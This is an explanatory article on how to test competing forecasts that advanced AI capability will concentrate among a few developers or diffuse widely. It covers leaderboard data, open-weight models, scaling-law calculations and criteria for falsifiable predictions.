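# How to Test Claims That Advanced AI Will Concentrate in a Few Hands or Spread

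## The claims that AI capability will concentrate or spread

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large models built by a few companies. Some forecasters expect the most capable systems to stay with a few developers because each generation costs so much to build. Others expect the same capabilities to spread widely as costs fall, some companies give their models away, and new developers enter the field. Both are structural claims, which means they are about who will have a capability rather than how fast it will advance or which company will lead.

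### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the program makes predictions about a vast body of text and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) uses "foundation model" for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The first and most expensive stage is pre-training. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a purpose with a smaller set of examples, and inference means running the finished model to produce answers.

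Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reach the same result with fewer calculations. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the usual example because it let developers train a language model across many chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that about every eight months, such progress doubles what a given amount of computing can achieve.

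Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier is the highest reached by any model that outsiders can use.

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers pay to send it requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar term "open-source" because many developers who publish weights hold back the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

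Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In an early example, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on answers from ChatGPT.

### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek made their case in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Their argument starts with the high cost of training, which a developer must pay before the model earns anything (they cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4). Each answer the model then produces costs very little. For example, a developer that spends $100 million on training must recover ten cents per answer if it sells one billion answers, but only one cent if it sells ten billion. Economists call this an economy of scale. An entrant therefore needs an enormous number of customers to match the leader's price.

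A model's breadth also lowers costs, because the same model, slightly adapted, can plan a holiday and check computer code. One company can therefore serve many industries more cheaply than separate companies could serve one each, which is called an economy of scope. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would be efficient in one sense, because companies that train large models for the same tasks duplicate each other's spending.

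The inputs needed to build a leading model are also hard for newcomers to get. Advanced chips are expensive and in short supply, and large technology companies control much of the data that people generate online. Few engineers know how to build a leading model, and most of those who do already work for the leaders, so a newcomer has to pay them to move. Secrecy makes it harder still to catch up. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and design. Vipra and Korinek were partly answering a leaked memo of May 2023, in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors, and that small models like Alpaca could come close to large ones by training on their outputs. They cited later research which found that such imitators were convincing on general questions but fell well short of the originals in breadth and depth.

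They expected one producer or a small number at the frontier, and intense competition behind it, because a model that doesn't have to be the best requires fewer chips and less specialised staff. The existence of many developers with second-rank models therefore fits their forecast and is not evidence against it.

The market changed quickly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), revised fourteen months after its first draft, described fierce competition, "in stark contrast" to that draft. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. This is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because the original GPT-4 was by then twenty months old. The closeness of the top four is stronger evidence against a drift towards monopoly, although four is still a small number of producers. Based on the leaderboard's scores, OpenAI's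 best model had only about a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic, on a given request.

Korinek and Vipra kept their argument about costs but softened their forecast. They wrote that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration, and kept that wording in the journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025). *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes one way a wide gap could return. A leading developer might use its own AI to build each new generation faster than the last.

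### The case for diffusion

The opposing case has no single founding text. Its supporters combine several arguments, and these do different work.

Efficiency gains are available to all developers. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. With a fixed budget, a developer's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) therefore nearly quadruples each year and is about sixty times as large after three years. These gains alone don't help anyone catch up, because the richest developers get them too and also raise their spending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of capability while also letting the leaders move beyond it.

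Diminishing returns could close the gap between leaders and followers. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of a model's avoidable error in predicting text. The next tenfold increase removes about 30 percent of what is left, which is a smaller improvement for ten times as much compute. A leader therefore gains less from each tenfold increase than a follower that starts with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the two eventually converge, at least on measures of this sort. However, the scaling law describes models that learn from a fixed body of human text, and the researchers say they do not know whether it holds for systems that learn from data they generate themselves.

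AI methods spread when developers publish them. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its models with techniques described in public technical reports, which any research team can read. One of these is a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step, which cuts the computing bill. Methods will spread this way only as long as developers keep publishing, and Vipra and Korinek had already recorded a turn towards secrecy in 2023.

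Open weights spread capability further, because users who download a finished model pay only to run it, not to train it. But the download doesn't give them the means to build the next model. A thousand companies might run the same open model and still depend on a single developer for its successor. Whether that counts as diffusion depends on what the forecaster meant by the word.

### Who holds which view

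The computer scientist Andy Konwinski gives one of the plainest recent statements of the concentration view in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and sees the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the strongest researchers gathering in a few closed companies. The economics writer Noah Smith reached a similar worry by looking at demand. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (Noahpinion, April 2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed dominant while Meta and xAI struggled to keep up. He thought computer security could widen their lead, because a defender probably needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, so both sides keep paying for the best one on sale. Smith allowed that followers might catch up if progress slowed, and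 he quoted the economist Jason Furman, who had found the leading edge "fiercely competitive".

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals after a financial crash like those of the railroad era. This route to concentration does not depend on training costs.

Grogan holds the strongest form of the diffusion view. He argues that the era of foundation models is over, that open models have reached frontier performance, and that pre-training at scale gives no company a lasting advantage. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, presents a milder version and urges the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, belatedly, OpenAI.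 The text that Microsoft published promises stronger competition and widely shared benefits "with the right choices", so the letter is more an argument for a policy than a forecast.

Much of what the heads of AI companies say on the subject makes no prediction that later events could contradict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a world in which one company or government controls AI "very, very bad", according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Amodei was describing the present, and Altman was describing a danger without predicting that it would happen.

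Much recent research takes a mixed view. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, expect "concentration in some areas; diffusion in others". They argue that a capability with a natural ceiling spreads because followers eventually reach the ceiling too, while one without a ceiling can stay with whoever spends most. The three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, the most formal argument for diffusion, also co-wrote this paper, so they had narrowed their argument within a year, much as Korinek and Vipra had narrowed theirs.

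Others divide the question by stage of production. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, counted 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by nearly 80 percent over the same period. It also found that very few companies supply chips and cloud computing, and the organisation expects the risks to competition to grow. For the Decentralization Research Center, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen concluded in October 2026 that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but that working alternatives exist at every other stage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, found that frontier model development looks fragmented by organisation but highly concentrated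 by country, because nearly all the models come from the United States and China.

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (December 2026) calls the structure of the market unsettled and takes no position on whether AI capability will concentrate or spread. He sorts the market's possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
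|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Many producers sell similar models, as with generic medicines | A few giant producers sell similar models, as with crude oil |
| **Models distinct** | Specialist producers lead in separate fields | A few giant producers lead everywhere |

In the crude-oil case, the gap between the leading models has almost vanished, as believers in diffusion would expect, but only a handful of companies can afford to build such a model. A narrow gap and a large number of producers are separate predictions to test, because either can come true without the other.

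### Why the answer matters

Concentration matters partly because, as Korinek and Vipra argue, if AI comes to do most intellectual work, control of the market for it would bring unprecedented political and social influence. Konwinski gives a smaller, more concrete example from 2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers if a customer appeared to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes the decision itself less than Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it. Depending on a few suppliers also carries practical risks. Vipra and Korinek point out that a fault in one widely used model would pass into every product built on it, and that a supplier that withdrew access could ruin the businesses that relied on it.

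There are also arguments for concentration. Vipra and Korinek accept that companies under less competitive pressure may release products less hastily and spend more on safety research. Konwinski considers the instinct to centralise dangerous technology reasonable but mistaken. If the risks are grave, he wants more researchers to be able to study the systems, and a well-funded public research commons to give them access.

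The other reason is the number of actors that any rule has to reach. With a few producers, a regulator knows whom to inspect, and Vipra and Korinek suggest treating the leading developers rather like public utilities, with requirements on price, quality and equal access. They also warn that large companies are good at shaping the rules that bind them. If frontier-level capability spreads, Fogelson and colleagues expect that regulation may need compliance from many actors, or else enforcement through the hardware itself, for which much of the technology and political will are still missing. Open weights make enforcement harder still. Özcan and colleagues stress that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. If a government plans for a handful of companies and hundreds emerge,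 its rules will miss most of them. If it plans for spread and capability concentrates instead, its restrictions on open models could remove competitors that the leaders would otherwise have faced.

### The evidence offered against concentration

People who doubt that capability will stay with a few developers usually offer three kinds of evidence. The first is falling training costs. Grogan relies heavily on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million. The second is the progress of open models such as Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, eleven days after launch. The third is the arrival of new developers. Korinek and Vipra themselves cite xAI, which had a model among the top three on the leaderboard within seventeen months of its founding.

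## Turning a claim into a prediction that can fail

None of this evidence can count against the concentration view until that view is stated precisely. Someone defending Vipra and Korinek's forecast can place every cheap training run, good open model and new company among the many competitors behind the frontier. The diffusion view is just as hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a free model might match today's leading closed model next year.

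The slogan "a few companies will control AI" leaves a forecaster six things to settle: what is concentrated, which actors count, whether the capability is a fixed level or the moving frontier, what threshold decides the matter, what date it is judged on, and which data source is used.

### What is concentrated

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed thinking about AI's future as a spectrum, from rapid progress inside one organisation to progress across many organisations and countries. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, replied on a forum that people use the word in three senses:

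- **Development:** how many organisations build the most advanced models.
- **Service provision:** how many companies run models and sell access to them.
- **Control:** how many people decide what AI systems actually do.

Development, services and control can be concentrated to different degrees. One developer could license its model to hundreds of hosting companies, which would concentrate development but spread the supply of services. A few hosts could also serve billions of users who each set their own tasks, which would concentrate services but spread control. In October 2024, Barnett judged that a small number of developers led, that services were probably consolidating, and that control was still diffuse. On that reading, someone who looked only at developers and someone who looked only at users would have given opposite answers, each correct for the group they examined.

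A commenter objected that the three senses are linked, because whoever dominates development or hosting can cut off everyone else, which leaves users in control only until a supplier decides otherwise. Barnett compared AI to rented servers. Amazon could in principle seize the machines it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money and lets them run what they like. Contracts and law could protect AI users much as they protect a bank's depositors. He conceded that observers might think control was diffuse and later discover that a company or government had held it.

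That concession makes claims about control hard to test, because ordinary use looks the same whether or not the supplier could take over. A forecaster making a claim about control should name a conflict between a supplier and its users and predict who will get their way. For example: "By the end of 2028, a leading developer will withdraw a model from a large business customer, and the customer will have no equivalent service within thirty days." Claims about development are easier to check, since outsiders can compare the models developers release.

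### Which actors count

Even a good count of developers can support several stories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists six developers in the top tier of Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by users' votes. These were their ratings in March 2026:

| Developer | Country | Rating | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1,503 | 0 |
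| xAI | United States | 1,495 | 8 |
| Google | United States | 1,494 | 9 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1,481 | 22 |
| Alibaba | China | 1,449 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1,424 | 79 |

The top tier includes six companies, which some people would call a few and others many. Those companies come from two countries, and Stanford HAI judges that the gap between the two has "effectively closed". A forecaster who wants to know whether advanced AI will spread to anyone who can download a model would compare open-weight models with closed ones. The same survey found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

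Ownership complicates the count of companies. Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies that had invested in leading developers in 2023. Microsoft had backed both OpenAI and Inflection AI, and Nvidia had backed both Inflection AI and Cohere. Before anyone starts counting, the forecaster has to define whether two developers with a common investor are two actors or one. A simple rule is to count two companies as one only when the same owner holds more than half of each.

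### A fixed level or the moving frontier

The same trend can look like diffusion or concentration depending on whether the forecaster tracks a fixed level of capability or the best available at each date. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives the reason in a short formal model. In slightly simplified notation, a model's performance is

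p = fₜ(i)

where i is the money a developer invests in computing and fₜ is the rate at which money turns into performance in year t. Better chips and algorithms raise fₜ every year. Choose a fixed level of performance, p\*, and the investment needed to reach it falls each year, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect. Now compare a leader that invests 100 with a follower that invests 10. Both get better models as fₜ rises, which is the performance effect, but fₜ(100) stays above fₜ(10).

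The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can be a misleading guide to costs at the frontier. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone who used that task to test the claim that AI will spread would have found it almost completely confirmed. Yet in 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million.

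The formal model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues give two conditions under which a follower can catch up. The first is that performance reaches a ceiling, as it did when programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and the leaders had almost nothing left to gain. The second is that a leader publishes its model's weights.

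Which version to choose depends on the forecaster's concern. For a capability such as designing a biological weapon, the fixed level matters most, because a weak actor who reaches it is dangerous even if someone else has a better model. For trading or litigation, the moving frontier matters more, because rival AI systems compete directly and, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

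A forecaster who chooses the frontier also has to say whether it includes models that are not generally available. In May 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that only a select group could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, though Anthropic expected to offer models of that class to all customers within weeks. Until then, a rival that matched the best generally available model would have reached the public frontier but still trailed the actual one.

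### Threshold, date and source

The *State of AI Report*, which publishes predictions each year and scores them a year later, shows what happens when these details are vague. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", giving two leaderboards as examples. Before the prediction was scored, the report's commentary *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* discussed whether a Chinese model could reach first place and hold it long enough to change the market's perception, although the prediction did not require the lead to last or to change anyone's perception.

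In July 2026 Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board, and State of AI Report scored the prediction a hit. It added that this was a lead on one task and not "overall or sustained model supremacy". The score is fair to the prediction as written, but the same result would not have satisfied a prediction that required three months in first place on the overall board.

A threshold therefore needs a number, and the result can depend on which number is chosen. In Stanford HAI's figures, counting the leader, three companies are within 10 points of the top rating, four are within 25, and six are within 80. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the higher-rated model about 54 percent of the time if it led by 25 points, and about 61 percent of the time if it led by 80.

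The forecaster should choose the date with the same care, because gaps between models widen and narrow. A prediction that open-weight models would come within 1 percent of closed ones was true in August 2024 and false in March 2026. Several readings spread over a year give a better test than a single reading, which might fall just after one company's launch and just before its rival's. The forecaster should also name a second data source in case the first shuts down or changes its method.

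### Observations that separate the two claims

Richards Heuer described a procedure intelligence analysts use for this kind of problem in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the rival hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each hypothesis. Heuer compares evidence that fits them all to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness.

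In the table below, concentration means a few developers keep a clear lead as the frontier advances. Diffusion means more developers reach the frontier and the rest get steadily closer to it.

| Observation | If capability is concentrating | If capability is spreading | Does it test anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's capability becomes cheaper | Expected | Expected | **No** |
| More companies sell models that trail the frontier | Expected | Expected | **No** |
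| An open-weight model ties with the best closed one on a test where both score nearly full marks | Expected | Expected | **No** |
| An outsider leads one specialised leaderboard for a few weeks | Possible | Expected | Slightly |
| Over several generations, open-weight models take less and less time to match the best closed model | Unlikely | Expected | Yes |
| The number of developers close to the best model doubles | Unlikely | Expected | Yes |
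| Newcomers repeatedly reach the frontier on a small fraction of the leaders' spending | Very unlikely | Expected | Yes |
| A leader withholds its best model and nobody else offers an equal for a year | Expected | Unlikely | Yes |

The rows marked "No" cover much of what people cite in this debate. A fall in the price of an old capability doesn't favor either side, because both predicted it. A tie on an easy test is uninformative because the test can't show a lead beyond its maximum score. Entry by a newcomer is informative only with the condition about spending. Without that condition, a newcomer with billions of dollars would count as evidence against the view that only companies with billions of dollars can compete.

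Heuer advises analysts to try to disprove each hypothesis instead of collecting support for it, since they can find a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable one. For diffusion, that means looking for evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind or that the top group is shrinking. Stanford HAI found a wider gap in March 2026. This evidence is limited, because it compares two dates and measures a difference in scores instead of the time open models take to catch up, but people who expect diffusion should still count it against their view. People who expect concentration should likewise count a doubling of the top group against theirs.

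The absence of expected evidence can also count against a claim. Heuer asks what an analyst should expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and then whether it is there. If frontier training were becoming affordable, newcomers with modest budgets should reach the frontier every year. Several years without one would count against diffusion, even though no single event would show that the prediction had failed.

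"Unlikely" and "expected" are rough terms, and a more careful forecaster would replace each with a probability. The ratio of the probabilities in the two columns, called the likelihood ratio, would measure how strongly the observation favors one claim over the other.

Two hypotheses may also be too few. In Gahntz's crude-oil market, open models might keep pace while the number of developers stayed small. The row on catching up would then support diffusion and the row on the number of developers would support concentration, so the forecasters would have to score the two rows separately.

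### How a claim escapes refutation

A forecaster can still rescue a well-worded prediction after it fails, and both sides can make the same moves.

| Move | In defence of concentration | In defence of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the frontier | "Open models have matched the leaders at coding, but the real frontier is now scientific research." | "Open models trail at research, but they do everything that most people need." |
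| Redefining the number | "Six companies is still a few." | "Two companies is already competition." |
| Postponing the date | "The next generation will be too expensive for the followers." | "The next open model will close the gap." |
| Calling the result temporary | "The follower's success won't last." | "The leader's advantage won't last." |

Any of these replies may be true in a given case. A lead on one leaderboard, for example, is often temporary. But relying on such replies repeatedly is a problem. Mayer (2012), a biologist writing about how to tell science from pseudoscience, calls a research programme degenerating when it only moves from one escape to the next.

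The idea comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists should not drop a theory at its first failure. As Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises him, they may keep the core of a theory and adjust the assumptions around it, which he called its protective belt. An adjustment is healthy if it leads to new, testable predictions, but a theory starts to degenerate when its adjustments only absorb failures. The discovery of Neptune is the classic example of a healthy adjustment. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws gave for it, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They used this assumption to work out where to look, and found the planet there.

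By this standard, *Meek Models* seems to narrow its argument legitimately, because the narrower version makes a new prediction. Open models should catch up where a capability has a ceiling, but could keep trailing where it has none. Korinek and Vipra's revision is harder to judge, because it uses both "may" and "tendency", so almost no result could contradict it. Their suggestion that a leader could use its own AI to speed up its research is more useful. It implies that the gap should widen once a leader has automated much of that research, and a forecaster could put a date on that.

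Mark Zuckerberg's statements about open models show how a claim that AI will spread can become impossible to test. In 2024 Meta's chief executive said the company was taking the "next steps towards open-source AI becoming the industry standard". Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 he was saying Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with a model called Muse Glimmer, but Fortune (2026) described an American market increasingly dominated by companies that sell access to closed models. In an essay that month Zuckerberg argued that AI should be "broadly distributed", while Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with its closed rivals. Read as a forecast, the 2024 statement never failed because it had no date, and the 2026 statement cannot fail because it is about what ought to happen.

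To revise a prediction fairly, the forecaster therefore records the old one as a miss, then commits to a new one that could fail on evidence nobody has seen yet. Changing the source of the measurement is a separate matter, and is reasonable if a leaderboard closes or its owner discovers that a developer has cheated, provided that the forecaster would have made the same change after a favourable result.

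### From slogan to final wording

Suppose someone says "a few companies will control AI" and explains that they mean development. Their claim is now "a few companies will build the best models". If that prediction fails, they can no longer defend it by saying that a few companies control or host the models.

The actors are companies, and companies with the same majority owner count as one. A company that only fine-tunes another developer's model doesn't count, because the claim is about who can build one. The capability is whatever the frontier is at the time of measurement, since nobody disputes that older capabilities spread. Only models on general sale count, because outsiders can't compare the others. This slightly favours the claim that AI will spread, because if the leaders keep their best models private, the public frontier will look more crowded than the actual one.

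For the threshold, a company is at the frontier if its best model is within 25 points of the top of Arena's overall board, and "a few" means four or fewer. The forecaster takes four readings during 2028 to avoid the accident of a single launch. The final wording is:

> On the first day of January, April, July and October 2028, no more than four companies will have a generally available model within 25 points of the top score on Arena's overall text leaderboard. The prediction succeeds if this is true on at least three of the four dates and fails otherwise.

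Finding five companies on any two of those dates would refute the prediction. Releasing a cheaper version of a 2027 model or leading the web development leaderboard for a month would not.

The diffusion forecaster needs a prediction that is just as exposed:

> On at least three of the same four dates, eight or more companies will have a generally available model within 25 points of the top.

If the count stays at six all year, both predictions fail. Four companies met the condition in March 2026, so the concentration prediction succeeds if nothing changes, while the diffusion prediction succeeds only if the number doubles. A success for concentration would therefore be weaker evidence than a success for diffusion. A forecaster who expects the leaders to pull further ahead should predict three companies or fewer.

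Users' votes are also a debatable measure of ability, because a voter may not be able to tell which of two expert answers is correct. The forecasters can agree on a different measure and a threshold to suit it, but only before the first reading. If the count is five in January and again in April, the concentration forecaster has lost, even if one of the five drops out by July.

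## Choosing a measure of the capability gap

Before the first reading, the two forecasters also have to agree on how to express the gap between a leader and a follower, because that choice alone can decide the result. Suppose the follower's model completes 90 percent of a set of tasks and the leader's completes 99 percent. A year later, the follower's model completes 99 percent and the leader's completes 99.9 percent.

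| Measure | First year (follower, leader) | Second year (follower, leader) | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90%, 99% | 99%, 99.9% | Shrinks from 9 points to 0.9 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 100, 10 | 10, 1 | Stays at ten to one |
| Average run of successes before a failure | 9, 99 | 99, 999 | Grows from 90 tasks to 900 |

Someone who expects diffusion could cite the first row, someone who expects concentration could cite the third, and both would be reporting the results correctly. The third row uses a formula from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, in which the average run is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of completing one task. They argued that a score near its maximum can still leave room for a great deal of useful improvement.

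The most formal argument for convergence uses a single measure, a model's error in predicting text, and its conclusion doesn't hold for every other measure.

### The gap in loss

Gundlach and colleagues measure ability by loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. In the scaling law they use, loss falls as a power of effective compute, C:

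L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest is avoidable and shrinks by about 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

Now take two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 calculations. One spends $1,000 on every new model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. (The largest models' training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and the researchers divided that by the 1.4-fold yearly gain from better hardware.) Both developers share the yearly gains from chips and algorithms, so the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the frontier developer's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times. After t years, the gap in loss is

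G(t) = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

where 0.85 is the avoidable loss that both had at the start. At first the two terms are equal and there is no gap. The frontier developer's term then falls faster, which opens one. But neither term can fall below zero, so once the frontier developer has removed most of its avoidable loss, the other developer has more left to remove and starts to catch up. The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed:

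t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

| Years since the start | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, frontier | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference between the two losses rises, peaks and then shrinks, as it must for the argument to hold, but their ratio, shown in the last column, keeps growing. So even with loss, the measure that best supports convergence, a forecaster who divided the two values instead of subtracting them would report that the follower was falling further behind every year.

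The time until the gap peaks is counted from the year when the fixed budget was enough to build the best model in the world. The researchers estimate that this was 2017 for $1,000, so the peak came around 2020. OpenAI spent roughly $25,000 to $50,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, which puts the peak for that budget in the early to mid 2020s. Larger budgets have later peaks, so anyone who says the gap will soon start to close has to name the budget, because otherwise they can always point to one whose peak hasn't come yet.

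The exponent matters even more. An influential estimate from 2020 put it at 0.057, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 12 percent of the avoidable loss. With that value, the formula gives a peak after about nine years (the researchers round it to ten), and the peak for GPT-2's budget moves from about 2022 to about 2028. A gap that was still widening in 2026 would therefore be consistent with the argument under the 2020 estimate, but would count against it under the exponent that gives the 2022 peak.

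Faster spending by the leader makes the peak higher but also earlier. Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long, because twenty years of it would turn $1,000 into about $113 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Gundlach and colleagues also modelled a leader whose spending growth slows or stops after five years. The gap barely changed, because by then extra spending reduces loss so little.

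### What a small gap in loss is worth

Nobody uses a model for its loss, so the researchers translated the gap into terms that are easier to judge.

One way to translate loss into capability is to use scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to religion. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. The gap in scores between the leading developer and the other developer starts small, widens when the leader reaches the steep part of the curve, and narrows when both approach the top. If a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

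However, the top of their curve was too low. It levelled off at 80 percent because no model in their data had scored higher, which implied that even the best possible model would succeed only 33 percent of the time on a task needing five correct answers. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1, and puts the practical maximum at about 93 percent because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A ceiling of 93 percent would raise the limit on the five-answer task to about 70 percent. Neither ceiling measures how much law or religion models still have to learn, because the first came from the sample of models and the second from mistakes in the exam.

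The other translation is the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. This is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which comes to 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Gundlach and colleagues take the rising number as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so the observer would still find the better model quickly. A human reader would need far more text, and the researchers include a factor to allow for that.

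Average loss can also hide a large difference in a narrow skill. Very little human writing consists of arithmetic, so a model that can't add may have almost the same average loss as one that can. But a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those few tokens well. The researchers accept that two models with nearly equal loss could therefore differ greatly in ability, particularly in a contest where each side looks for the other's weaknesses.

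### How the prediction fared against real models

Gundlach and colleagues had no reliable figures for what most models cost to train, so they started with prices, using a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models. They compared the best score of any model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, with the best score among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use. The gap between the two scores narrowed very quickly.

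This supports a separate part of their theory, about running models. They estimate that the size of model a fixed payment can run grows about ninefold a year. A model ten times larger, if trained in the most efficient way, has had about a hundred times the training compute, so a customer with a fixed budget gains access to larger models much faster than a developer with a fixed budget can train them. Eventually the customer can afford to run the best model, and the gap disappears. But the cheap model may come from the same rich company as the expensive one, so the price comparison is good evidence that buyers can get near-frontier performance for little money, but not that a small developer can build a model that good.

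For training, they used the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, and the result was inconclusive. If anything, the gap between small models and the best models looked constant or growing. They acknowledge that parameter count is a poor stand-in, because only developers of open models publish it and because techniques such as distillation can make a small model much better than its size suggests.

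They date the period when seven-billion-parameter models were state of the art to about 2023 and predict a peak around 2027, so a wide gap in 2025 fits the theory. But the widest gap in their MMLU-Pro data came in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the theory predicts. The starting date is also open to question, because GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. An earlier start would make the predicted peak earlier by the same number of years.

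MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief for general readers, describes the data as "suggestive, but still sparse". That is fair to the price comparison and perhaps generous to the training comparison. The derivation shows that convergence in loss follows from its assumptions, but whether developers on fixed budgets were actually catching up was still an open question when the researchers finished the paper.

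### Bounded and unbounded measures

In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues asked which other measures behave like loss. They considered any score, P(C), that changes smoothly with effective compute, C, and never falls as compute rises. They then imagined two developers whose compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the developers' scores always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

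Every bounded measure is meek, because the follower eventually reaches the ceiling too.

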